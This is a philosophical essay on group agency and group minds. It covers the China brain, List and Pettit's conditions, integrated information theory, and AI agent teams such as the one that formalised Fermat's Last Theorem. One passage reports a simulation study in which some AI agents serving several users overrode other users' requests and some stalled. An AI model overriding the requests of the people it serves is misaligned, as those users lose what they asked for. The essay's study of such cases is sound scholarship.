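Knobe and Prinz had replied that a company could behave in a way that resembles depression. If Microsoft's cash flow fell, for example, its departments might stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes. Sytsma and Machery answer that a company could be organised like this, but that this doesn't show the participants imagined Acme that way. In another of Knobe and Prinz's studies, a sorceress had enchanted a chair so that it could think, plan and complain. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 1.8 for Acme. An unusual body evidently doesn't stop people from ascribing feelings, but the chair, unlike Acme, also behaves like an individual.

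Sytsma and Machery say that researchers who want to find out whether people care what a system is made of should compare systems that function and behave alike. The China brain functions and behaves like the person it copies, but Acme is not like a person in these ways. The low ratings for Acme's feelings are therefore weak evidence that people would deny feelings to the China brain. The high ratings for Acme's beliefs and intentions are more relevant to agency, because they show that people don't find it absurd to talk about a group as though it had goals.

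In *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010), Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian question whether the intuition behind Block's example is universal. Participants in Hong Kong showed the same divide between thoughts and experiences, but the difference between what they ascribed to groups and to individuals was smaller than in the United States. Huebner and his colleagues also cite research by Yoshihisa Kashima and others, who found people in East Asia far more willing than Westerners to ascribe agency to a group. If the intuition varies with culture, it is a poor basis for a general claim about which things can have minds.

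Another finding suggests why the China brain in particular seems mindless. Waytz and Young (2012), in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, found that the more mind people ascribe to a group, the less they ascribe to its members. In their first study, 24 people judged 20 groups, including McDonald's, the New York Yankees, the US Marine Corps and all Facebook users. Block draws attention to the members' minds by saying that the little men might get bored or excited, which may make his readers less inclined to see a mind in the whole. This would be a bias, because the citizens' own thoughts don't determine whether the whole system has a goal.

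In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) also present evidence that people intuitively ascribe both agency and responsibility to groups. *The paradox of group mind* summarises earlier findings that people see less mental capacity in groups than in individuals, especially less capacity for experience.

It is harder to tell what people mean by such ascriptions. A sentence like "Acme wants to change its corporate image" may sound natural because readers take it to be about Acme's managers. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, examine whether ratings of this kind show that people distinguish things that can only think from things that can also feel. Experience is especially difficult to ask about because, as Reuter points out in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, people have no everyday word for it. "Consciousness" occurs about 21,000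 times in a large collection of American English, but roughly 13,000 of these uses come from academic articles and scientific blogs. Many people also use the word to mean being awake.

How much these surveys matter depends on the kind of functionalism. Analytic functionalists claim that ordinary people already think of mental states in terms of their roles. *The analytic functionalists were probably right* explains that this is an empirical claim, so people's reactions to cases like Block's are directly relevant to it. List bases his definition of agency on its usefulness in science, so a survey couldn't refute it. But the surveys make it harder for a critic to claim that common sense is clearly against him.

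### List's argument that group agents lack experience

Someone who accepts that firms and the China brain are agents can still ask whether they feel anything. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, argues that real group agents have little or no experience. He distinguishes experience from awareness, which means having information and being able to use it. The FBI, for example, can be aware of a fact in an investigation. A university is in a sense asleep during a holiday, when its offices are closed and its email is on automatic reply, though a scandal in the press might wake it.

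To decide whether groups have experiences, List needs a principle that connects a system's organisation with experience. He rejects the principle that every agent is conscious because it would probably count simple robots and thermostats as conscious. In this paper he allows that a thermostat might be an agent "in a very basic sense", but thinks we gain little by treating it as one. A principle that requires a living brain would exclude groups, but would not explain what about brains produces experience. On global workspace theory, a system is conscious if it has a central exchange that collects information from its parts and distributes it among them. A group could have such an exchange, but List doubts that this is enough for experience.

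He prefers integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, although he acknowledges that it is controversial. According to this theory, a system's level of consciousness rises with a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how far its parts depend on one another. In the simplified version that List uses, we divide the system into two sets of parts, A and B. We fix the present state of A, set B at random, and calculate how uncertain this makes the next state of A. We then do the same with A and B exchanged, and add the two results:

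EI(B→A) + EI(A→B).

EI(B→A) is the uncertainty in A's next state, measured in bits. We look for the division with the smallest total relative to the size of its smaller set, and Φ is the total for that division.

Suppose two lamps exchange states every second. If we know only the first lamp's current state, we have one bit of uncertainty about its next state. The same is true of the second lamp, so Φ is 2. If each lamp instead reverses its own state every second, neither depends on the other, and Φ is 0. Now take two separate pairs of lamps that exchange states within each pair. Each pair has a Φ of 2, but the four lamps together have a Φ of 0, because we can divide them into two pairs that don't affect each other.

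List thinks a company is more like the two separate pairs than like a brain, for three reasons. Its departments depend much more on what happens inside them than on one another. Its board would still work fairly well if a random process replaced some of its members, because the others would respond sensibly and the board has robust procedures. And most of a company's information processing happens inside people's heads, not in the connections between them. He concludes that the company's Φ is above zero but far below that of a mouse's brain.

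He also mentions a more sweeping argument, based on the "exclusion postulate" in Tononi's theory. Under this postulate, when one system contains others, only the level with the highest Φ is conscious. If each employee's brain has a higher Φ than the company, the company has no experience at all.

Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees, arguing that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, partly because it integrates enormous amounts of information. List replies that this is integration in an informal sense, which doesn't guarantee a high Φ. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List rejects group consciousness too quickly, since groups could in principle have the kind of integration he thinks consciousness requires.

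List allows that a science-fiction group could have a higher Φ, and the telephone version of the China brain seems to be one. It has no more self-contained parts than the brain it copies. If we replaced half the citizens with a random process, the others couldn't respond sensibly, because their instructions don't allow them to improvise. Almost all of the system's processing depends on the calls between citizens, since each citizen only has to know whom to ring. All three of List's reasons therefore fail here. If the pattern of calls reproduces how the neurons depend on one another, the system should have about the same Φ as the brain it copies.

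The exclusion postulate might still rule out experience in the system, but this could depend on which people the government had recruited. Their brains have different values of Φ, some perhaps higher than that of the copied brain and some lower. Such a strange dependence is a reason to doubt the postulate, which Schwitzgebel rejects.

The theory that List uses to deny that companies have experiences may imply that the China brain has them. Having experiences would not affect whether it is an agent, but it would affect how we should treat it. List holds that a group's rights must ultimately rest on the rights and interests of individuals, because only individuals matter for their own sake. If the China brain could suffer, it would be an exception to this rule, and the citizens would have a reason to think carefully before shutting it down.

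## Wholes that contain agents: a car with its driver, a nation, a team of AI agents

The citizens in the China brain have goals of their own, but these don't affect where the artificial body goes. In most wholes that contain agents, the parts' goals have much more influence on what the whole does. A car, for example, goes where its driver wants. Vuko Andrić argues that List and Pettit's theory nevertheless makes a car together with its driver a rational agent over and above the driver. He finds this absurd and concludes that we should reject the theory.

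### A car with its driver

As Andrić describes the theory, churches, companies and political parties are not only agents but highly rational ones. They are also autonomous, because we can't easily reduce their beliefs and desires to those of their members. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A car with its driver has representational and motivational states and acts on the basis of both.
2. These states are at least as rational as those of a company.
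3. The car with its driver is autonomous in relation to the driver.
4. On List and Pettit's theory, anything of which all this is true is a rational agent over and above its members.
5. Therefore the theory implies that a car with its driver is a rational agent over and above the driver, which is absurd.

The first premise is easy to grant. Suppose Ruth is driving to the airport, hears that the motorway is closed and takes another road. The whole made up of Ruth and her car contains a state that carries information about the motorway, another that sets the destination, and wheels that respond to both. But both states are in Ruth's head, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise, which is Andrić's focus.

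List and Pettit use a court with three judges to model a group's autonomy. If the judges vote separately on each of two questions, the court finds the defendant liable even though two of the judges think he isn't. We therefore can't infer the verdict from what most of the judges think about liability, but their votes on the two questions, together with the voting rule, still determine it. In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, Flanagan (2017) argues that List and Pettit need an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention, and he rejects their conclusion that group agency is irreducible.

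A car with its driver can have the same modest independence. Suppose Ruth glances at her phone, believing the road ahead is clear. The car's radar detects a stationary lorry, and the car brakes. Together, car and driver have acted as if there were a lorry ahead, although Ruth, the only human involved, believed there wasn't.

A defender might reply that the driver's attitudes already explain everything the car does. This is true of an old car without radar. If Ruth had wanted to go to the beach, the car would have gone there, and nothing else in the car could have changed its destination. Adding a second agent that also wants to reach the airport would not improve the explanation.

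List and Pettit have to be careful with this reply, because a critic can use it against group agency. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, argues that realism about group agents fails once we analyse how the individuals in a group interact. In the court, the judge who accepts only the obligation thinks the defendant isn't liable. To predict the court's verdict, we have to know what this judge wants. If he cares more about the verdict than about answering each question honestly, he can vote against the obligation too. The obligation then fails by two votes to one, and the court finds the defendant not liable, as it would have if it had voted directly on liability.

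We can compare the two cases by changing something about the whole while its members keep their own beliefs and goals, and seeing whether the result changes. If a mechanic reverses Ruth's steering, she learns to turn the wheel the other way and still drives to the airport. If judges who vote honestly change their voting rule, they reach a different verdict. But judges who vote strategically may compensate for the rule as Ruth compensates for the steering, and in that case we have little reason to say the court has a view of its own. So whether a court is an agent in addition to its judges depends partly on how they treat its procedures. List and Pettit can accept this, since they never claimed that every group with a voting rule is an agent.

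The radar case needs a different reply. The car and driver together have no attitudes of their own. The state that registered the lorry belongs to the braking system, which has the goal of avoiding collisions. The braking system may be a very simple agent or only a device like the wall thermostat. Either way, the driver and the braking system control the wheels at different moments, and we don't need a third agent to explain what happens. We don't need one either when Ruth wants to drive at 130 km/h and a limiter holds the car at 110. The car does 110 because the limiter is set to that speed, not because Ruth and the car have jointly settled on it.

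A goal that survives a change of driver isn't enough to make a vehicle and its driver a single agent, either. A coach to Lisbon that changes drivers at midnight still goes to Lisbon, but it does so because both drivers follow the company's timetable. The coach and both drivers are parts of the company's operation, so the goal that outlasts each driver's shift is the company's.

Some vehicles do carry a group agent. Suppose a rally driver and her co-driver have agreed to take no risks while they are in the lead, and they rely on written notes about bends that neither of them remembers. If they change the plan or the notes, they drive differently, although each wants to win as much as before. Calling the crew an agent isn't absurd. Andrić's third premise is therefore false of ordinary drivers, but his objection shows that List and Pettit need a stricter account of autonomy, one that requires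 more than the whole sometimes doing what no member intended.

### A manipulated economy and the United States

In the paper that introduced the China brain, Block also imagines a wealthy sheikh who takes control of Bolivia's economy and manipulates it until it has the functional organisation of a person. The inputs and outputs are money flowing in and out of the country. The internal states are economic conditions, such as national output growing at twice the banks' prime lending rate, and the sheikh can pick quantities no economist would bother to measure. Block aims the example at functionalists who describe inputs and outputs abstractly. If they require nerve signals instead, they exclude creatures without nerves.

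The three conditions are less abstract than this, because they require an agent to represent its environment and act on it. Suppose a fall in tin exports corresponds to the sheikh's seeing tea in the kitchen, and a rise in foreign debt corresponds to his walking there. The economy may then have a state that plays the same role in its organisation as his desire for tea. But the location of the tea doesn't affect tin exports, and a rise in foreign debt doesn't help the economy get tea. Any goals the economy has must concern things it can register and affect, such as its reserves of foreign currency. Similarly, Dennett's thermostat mechanism controls water rather than heat when someone connects it to a float.

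The sheikh's economy is harder to dismiss than Putnam's rock because the sheikh has arranged what would happen if other inputs arrived, so its organisation is real. If he maintained that organisation by intervening every day, the economy would be his puppet. If he wrote rules that banks and ministries then followed without him, the economy might be an agent, though a very strange one. In an ordinary economy, prices adjust constantly, but nothing specifies what they should all be. Its central bank is a better candidate for agency. A central bank with an inflation target of 2%, for example, raises interest rates when inflation reaches 4%.

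Schwitzgebel (2015) argues to materialists, who think that everything is material, that the United States as it actually exists is probably conscious. He says they should accept that rabbits are conscious, because rabbits are so much like us, and that intelligent aliens could be conscious despite having very different bodies. He imagines squid-like aliens whose brains are spread across detachable limbs that communicate by light, and mammoth-like ones with colonies of insects in their heads instead of neurons. If such creatures could be conscious, then a conscious being can have scattered parts or parts that are themselves animals. The United States exchanges vast amounts of information internally, pursues goals and protects itself, and Schwitzgebel thinks it responds to threats and opportunities at least as intelligently as a small mammal.

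Most of this also applies to agency, with fewer difficulties. List doubts that large information flows are enough for consciousness, but he already accepts that states are agents, and something with a scattered body can still have goals. It is harder to say which thing has the goals. When an army goes round a mountain instead of into it, or an intelligence service finds someone in hiding, the relevant functional states are in maps, reports and orders, which belong to organisations. The whole population also includes people who oppose the army's mission and people who have never heard of it. Schwitzgebel's examples are therefore better evidence that the federal government is an agent than that 300 million people together are one.

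Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, doubts that even well-organised groups have beliefs of the same kind as ours. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, and "belief" might similarly cover two different kinds of state. People put babies down for naps, learn songs about the alphabet and arrange to meet for coffee. Courts do none of these things, so Rupert would not be surprised if the states that produce human behaviour differed in kind from those that produce a court's verdicts.

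Rupert argues from functionalism that a person's state counts as a belief because of its role in a network of other states, including hope, fear, memory and dreaming. He highly doubts that a theory of courts or political organisations would describe a network with anything like this structure. List could describe belief in so little detail that the differences no longer mattered, but he would then have to show that this description explains something. Rupert finds the three conditions "too schematic to be satisfying". Cognitive scientists who explain human motivation in detail mostly describe mechanisms that groups are unlikely to have, and the game-theoretic models that List relies on cover only fragments of a psychology.

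This is a serious problem for List's argument from indispensability if he wants to conclude that firms have beliefs and desires like ours. Economists may need to mention a firm's preferences, but this doesn't show that those preferences belong in the same scientific category as human desires. Rupert allows that group states may be of great scientific interest even if they aren't cognitive.

The objection is weaker against the three conditions as a definition of agency. A spring trap and a pot of glue have little in common apart from catching mice, but both are mousetraps. Pettit can likewise count a robot and a company as agents without expecting psychologists to find much else that they share. But he then can't assume that what is true of human agents is also true of companies. He would need separate evidence to show, for example, that companies resent criticism or learn from punishment.

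### The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of AI agents running on an Anthropic model wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem is that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the agents' work took eleven days and about six billion tokens of output.

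Each agent could read the state of the project, work on a particular statement and submit a proof. If one route failed, it could look for another. Ana's calendar pipeline has the same basic arrangement, though its task is much easier. If her pipeline meets the three conditions, then the project contained dozens of agents.

Whether the team was also an agent depends largely on how it kept track of the work. According to Anthropic, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that members of Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped build. The platform is built around a single tree of statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on.

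The tree is a plausible representational state of the team. It recorded which of about 30,000 statements had proofs, and it changed when an agent submitted a proof that passed the checks. The unproved theorem at the top, together with the agents' tendency to work on the statements it still depended on, is a plausible motivational state.

The tree's record could also differ from what the members had registered. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, puts the completion of the proof just before 10:01 on the last evening. About three minutes later, one agent was still relying on an earlier reading in which the theorem was open. Agents could also agree that a statement was true while it was still unproved in the tree, because they usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. As with the court, we can't infer the team's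 position on a statement from what most of its members think.

The team also handled setbacks. On the ninth day, the agents found that a statement in one branch of the proof was false, corrected it, and completed the whole branch less than three hours later. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma in review, but another found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma.

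The comparison that counted against the car supports counting the team as an agent. If someone had put a different theorem at the top of the tree, the same agents, with the same model and abilities, would have worked on different statements. The failed attempts were roughly the opposite experiment, since the agents had the same aim but no such tree, and they soon stopped working as a team. The agents also shared the final goal, but so do the members of a rally crew, and List and Pettit don't require a group to want something its members don't.

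A human didn't control the team either. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon, but Anthropic says that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The three conditions therefore seem to count both the team and the dozens of agents in it as agents. This isn't a contradiction, since a company is also an agent made up of agents.

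A later experiment is harder to classify. Martin describes how a larger team of 1,000 agents, using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. This team had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct it. The agents started with 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The lead agent was instructed to divide the problem among the other 999. All the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

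If the team has a lead, one might say that the lead is the agent and the helpers are its instruments, as the car is Ruth's. Removing the lead halfway through would test this. If the helpers used the database to find the remaining gaps and kept filling them, the goal would not depend on the lead alone. If they finished their current tasks and stopped, the comparison with Ruth's car would be much more plausible.

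### Treating a group as one agent in a causal model

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a more general way to decide such cases. They count a group as a collective agent if we can predict its joint actions by treating them as the rational pursuit of a goal. They formalize this criterion using causal games and causal abstraction.

A causal game models how several decisions and their results affect one another. Each decision has a policy, which is a rule for choosing. In the main version of the definition, a decision-maker is an agent with a certain utility function if it would always adopt a policy that gives the highest expected utility, whatever the rest of the game was like. Trivial utility functions fit even a rock, so an agent counts as non-trivial only if some change elsewhere in the game would lead it to behave differently,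 which excludes the lectern.

Causal abstraction connects a detailed model with a simpler one. Suppose the detailed model includes every citizen of several countries, while the simple model has one decision-maker for each country. We need a way to translate the citizens' behaviour into the countries' behaviour, and changes to citizens, such as a new tax, into changes to countries. The simple model is a valid abstraction if we always get the same result whether we make a change in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the change first and then work out the outcome in the simple model. If a valid simple model represents a group as a single agent, the group is a collective agent.

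Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a machine-learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward each action will bring. Neither part aims at the reward itself. For a simple one-step version, they prove that a model with a single agent maximising the reward is a valid abstraction of the two. The whole therefore has a goal that neither part has, unlike the whole made up of Ruth and her car.

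Their other example is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country vote on how much it will pollute. Every citizen gains something from their own country's pollution and loses something from the world total, in different proportions. The simple model gives each country a utility function of the same form,

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²,

where q is the country's pollution and Q is the world total. A country that maximises this, taking the others' pollution as given, will choose

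q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

If there are two countries, each with A = 12, B = 1 and D = 0.5, each pollutes 3 units, for a total of 6. If a tax lowers A to 8 in the first country, its pollution falls to 1.5, but the second country's rises to 3.5 because the total has fallen to 5. So if countries behave like agents, we can predict how one will respond to a tax in another without knowing anything about individual voters.

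Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences many times, worked out how the citizens would then vote, and checked how well the simple model predicted the resulting pollution levels. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the levels from before the change. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves system, in which voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others, the simple model's average error was 0.062, compared with 1.254 for the baseline. When the median vote decided, the errors were 0.142 for the model and 1.248 for the baseline. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the model did slightly worse than the baseline, with an error of 5.077 compared with 4.645.

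The example shows that the same population can behave like one agent under one voting system but not under another. But the poor result for the random dictator is partly due to chance, since no model could predict who would be chosen. If the same citizen decided every time, the simple model would fit perfectly, because her utility function has exactly the form it assumes, and the country would count as a collective agent. Yet her goals alone would explain everything the country did, as with a car and its driver. We can use the method to test whether we may treat a whole as one agent, but not whether it is an agent over and above its parts.

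Jørgensen and colleagues say that rational, goal-driven behaviour may not be all there is to agency. Their approach is also deliberately behavioural, so a realist like List would treat a good fit as evidence of agency but still want to know what carries the group's goal. In the Fermat team, the tree carries that goal.

### Collections and collectives

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks the slightly different question of how to distinguish a mere collection of agents from an integrated group. He had groups of language-model agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others there are or what the others guessed. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

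Identical agents do badly at this task. Suppose ten agents have to reach 253. If they all guess 25, the total is 250, and if they all move up to 26, it is 260. They can go back and forth forever, because ten identical whole numbers never add up to 253. The group can succeed only if some agents behave differently from others.

Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. For example, a hall light may have a switch at each end and be on only when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, seeing one of them gives us no information about the light, but seeing both tells us whether it is on. One of his measures is

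I(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents of I(X now; V next).

Here V is the difference between the group's total and the target, X is one agent's guess (adjusted for its equal share of the target), and I is the amount of information one quantity gives about another. A positive result means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do, even when we add up the information from each guess.

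In the main experiment, Riedl ran 600 groups of ten agents using the model GPT-4.1. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received a persona, with an occupation, a personality and values. The rest received personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

All three conditions showed signs of synergy, but mainly when Riedl pooled the groups. On the measure above, only about 3.5% of individual groups were statistically significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The conditions differed more clearly in how the agents coordinated. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only with the instruction to think about others. Agents in that condition also settled into more distinct roles. But three agents gave no more information than the best pair among them, so the stability seems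 to have come from agents aligning in pairs rather than from a more complex structure.

The groups that received the extra instruction weren't significantly more successful overall. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy (information that the agents have in common), but neither predicted success on its own. This fits the game, in which the agents need to pursue the same total but make different contributions to it.

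Even a clear positive result would not show that a group is an agent. The two switches have perfect synergy, but the lighting circuit has no goal. Riedl notes that such structure also arises in simple systems and doesn't imply sophisticated cognition. A firm in which everyone keeps the same plan might have a lot of redundancy and little synergy, but still pursue its goal robustly. Riedl's test concerns how a group's parts fit together, which helps to explain how the group could act as a unit. The three conditions also require states that represent the world and set a goal.

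### Whether the members are separate agents

Some computer scientists doubt that teams of language models should be called multi-agent systems. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues argue that researchers have borrowed the term without the principles behind it, and that many of these systems lack autonomy, real social interaction and a structured environment. A program that sends a text to a "writer", then to a "critic", and then back to the "writer" may just be calling one model three times with different instructions, like the Lisbon chain.

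According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), current AI agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They have more trouble treating one another as lasting peers with their own goals and no fixed hierarchy.

These criticisms concern how many agents a system contains, so the whole system could still be an agent. Even if the "writer" and the "critic" aren't separate agents, the program that calls them might be one, since a pipeline can meet the three conditions without containing other agents. Better results don't show how many agents there are either. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* warns that a group doesn't demonstrate collective intelligence just because it outperforms a single query to a model. Researchers would have to give the group and the single model the same computing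 budget, then remove parts of the collaboration to see what difference they make.

The Fermat team holds up fairly well against La Malfa and colleagues' complaints. Its agents could choose among the open statements, they objected to one another's mistakes, and the tree gave them a structured environment. They all ran on the same model, but two calendar pipelines with different owners could also share a model, and each agent had its own current task and record of what it had done.

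A set of agents with different users is less likely to form a further agent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday tasks in which several people shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some stalled as the teams grew.

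The measures that helped varied with the task. Agents sharing a budget did better with a designated leader and clearly stated priorities. Agents placing food orders did better when they could not order until they had read their messages. None of these measures alone makes a group an agent, but priorities that belong to the whole group could guide its members in new situations. Pettit's strangers on the beach had no such priorities to guide them if the child had been on a cliff.

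## What each added condition would exclude

Clear priorities help a group partly by keeping its members from undoing one another's work, but a single system can also undo its own. Suppose Ana gives her calendar pipeline a second task, to keep Tuesday mornings free, and each cycle happens to handle only one task. At 9:00, the pipeline moves the budget meeting from Tuesday morning to a slot on Wednesday that is already full. At 9:10, it removes the overlap by moving the meeting back to Tuesday. By noon it has moved the meeting eighteen times, and the meeting is back in its original slot. Yet the pipeline represented the calendar correctly throughout, and every edit served one of its goals.

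### Unity of purpose

In *Representation and Agency* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that accounts of agency should include mechanisms that keep competing goals from undermining each other. In his example, he wants food but also wants his friends to think well of him, so he doesn't gorge himself at a buffet. This requires weighing the two goals in a fairly stable way. If he put food first at one moment and his reputation first at the next, he might achieve neither, however well he calculated each step.

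Interpretationists get some of this coherence automatically. They ascribe goals from patterns in a system's behavior, and a pipeline that keeps moving a meeting back and forth shows little of the pattern that would justify ascribing either goal. A realist like List can identify the pipeline's goals one at a time, by finding the task lines and checking that each affects the edits. This procedure doesn't require the goals to fit together, so Shea thinks a realist has to add that requirement. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, take Shea's argument further and suggest that realists should perhaps ascribe an agent's representations all together. That would bring List closer to the interpretationism he rejects. He can avoid this by saying that the pipeline really has both goals but lacks a way of reconciling them.

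Shea's coherence requirement does little to exclude the thermostat. The thermostat has only one goal, so it can't sacrifice that goal to another and is perfectly coherent. Shea treats coherence as one dimension of agency, and says that a system has more need of mechanisms that keep it coherent as its ways of choosing actions become more complex. He also considers a good deal of incoherence normal in people.

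The requirement suits group agents well. If List and Pettit's three judges also voted on liability, the court's rulings would contradict one another. The court can avoid this by deriving its verdict on liability from the other two votes, which is a mechanism for coherence. Even very small animals have a comparable mechanism. The water flea *Daphnia* uses several senses to find a depth that balances competing needs, such as feeding and avoiding predators.

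### Self-maintenance

A different proposal concerns where a system's goals come from. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three requirements for an agent:

- individuality: it distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the boundary;
- interactional asymmetry: it adjusts how it and its surroundings affect each other;
- normativity: it makes these adjustments according to a norm that its own organisation generates.

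A gas in a container fails the first requirement, because only the container holds it together. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor serves no norm of theirs, so it isn't an action. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth serves the kitten's needs, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three requirements.

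The second requirement is the hardest to state. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Measuring which side has more influence doesn't work either, because a diver in mid-air moves much like someone who has fallen off the same cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues instead use three equations:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

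Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each affects how the other changes, under certain background conditions. In the third, the system's state also changes some of those conditions, p, for some period. By pushing off, the diver changes the condition from standing on solid ground to falling freely, and gravity then causes the fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable. Abel and colleagues say that agency depends on this kind of choice.

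Their full definition explains all three requirements through self-maintenance. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others, supports at least one, and would run down if isolated. The agent also adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of these processes going. In a bacterium, for example, chemical reactions build a membrane that keeps them going by holding their ingredients together. The bacterium fuels these reactions by swimming towards sugar. If it swims the wrong way for long enough, it falls apart, so it can fail by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. A thermostat, by contrast, stays intact if the room gets cold.

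This excludes the thermostat, the tabletop robot and Ana's pipeline, because people set the norms that all three serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the proposal as requiring metabolic self-maintenance, and concludes that on this view artificial systems lack even minimal agency. But Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly refuse to restrict self-maintenance to metabolism. They think being alive is sufficient for agency when an organism has to regulate how its surroundings affect it, but not necessary, and they allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits could also form self-maintaining networks. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) similarly distinguishes "agentic" systems, such as those built on language models, from fully autonomous, self-producing "agential" ones, which so far are all biological.

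A company might qualify, because its sales pay the staff who make the goods it sells, and each part of the business would soon stop without the others. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this approach, unlike accounts based on intention, can show that systems with humans among their parts are autonomous agents.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an observer has to draw an agent's boundary, someone else must draw the observer's boundary, and so on forever. But an observer can discover a boundary rather than choose it, as with the China brain.

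The condition also makes agency depend on facts that seem irrelevant to it. Suppose two pipelines run identical vending-machine businesses. The owner of one pays for its computing, while the other has to pay from its profits or the provider will shut it down. The second much more plausibly maintains itself, yet both order stock, set prices and correct mistakes in the same way. A defender of the condition could say that only the second has anything at stake. That may matter to whether a system has interests, but it isn't obvious that a system must have interests to have goals.

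Animals sometimes act against their own survival, too. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, and her sting helps maintain the colony, not her. Taken literally, the definition implies that she isn't the agent of the sting, though the colony might be. This is a strange conclusion, because she found the bear and attacked it.

### Robust agency and reflection

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long et al., 2024) sets aside the broad sense of "agent" that includes thermostats and simple programs that learn to play noughts and crosses. It focuses on "robust agency", which it divides into three levels. An intentional agent has mental states that represent how things are, how they ought to be and what to do, and these states work together to turn perception into behaviour. A reflective agent can also accept or reject its own beliefs, desires and intentions. A rational agent can also consider whether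 these are justified, and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

The first level is very close to List's three conditions and no better at excluding the thermostat. The strip, the dial and the contact could supply the three states it requires. Long and colleagues could reply that these aren't mental states, but they would then have to explain what makes a state mental. In a footnote, they leave open whether playing the role of a belief or desire is enough, or whether having one must also feel like something.

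They have a practical reason to care, because they want to know which AI systems could matter morally for their own sake. They argue that robust agency could realistically be enough for this, even without consciousness. On some theories of welfare, a being's life goes better when its desires are satisfied, whether or not it feels anything. Combined with a very permissive account of desire, such a theory implies that warming the room benefits the thermostat. This makes it riskier to accept the thermostat as an agent, but the step from agency to welfare is disputed. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that Fanciullo opposes extending leading theories of welfare to current language agents, and that Veit thinks only sentient beings have welfare at all.

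The higher levels exclude the thermostat because it can't reject its own setting. They resemble Pauer-Studer's demand that an agent assess what it does, and they come partly from Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that only persons care about which desires move them. But Frankfurt was explaining how persons differ from other agents, so he did not make reflection a condition on agency in general.

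David Velleman argued that beliefs and desires don't amount to the agent's own involvement, because a person can disown his motives. A man who has given up smoking, for example, may find himself reaching for a cigarette. His desire for it and his belief about where it is cause the movement, but he disowns the desire. Velleman proposed that a desire to act in accordance with reasons must play the agent's role. Alfred Mele replied that the agent is simply the human being who acts. The smoker does take part in reaching for the cigarette, though in a defective way.

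Mele's reply is convincing, and there are two more reasons not to require reflection. Hurley's *Making Sense of Animals* argues that an animal can have reasons of its own without concepts of them. It can try one means to an end, fail, and try another, and its perceptions and intentions can make an action reasonable from its point of view. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* adds that higher rational capacities depend on a more basic power to start and control one's own movements. If so, reflection can't be what turns movement into action, because a creature must be able to move itself before it can reflect on what it does.

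### The conditions compared

Here are the verdicts under all eight conditions, including those from earlier cases. "Learning" means that the system's rules change because of what it has done, as Kagan and colleagues require, and "unity of purpose" means that its goals don't undermine one another. An author's name before a verdict means that the author states or clearly implies it. The other verdicts are inferences from the wording of the conditions.

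| Case | Situational robustness | Variable realization | Self-contained organisation | Learning | Unity of purpose | Self-maintenance | Critical reasoning | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
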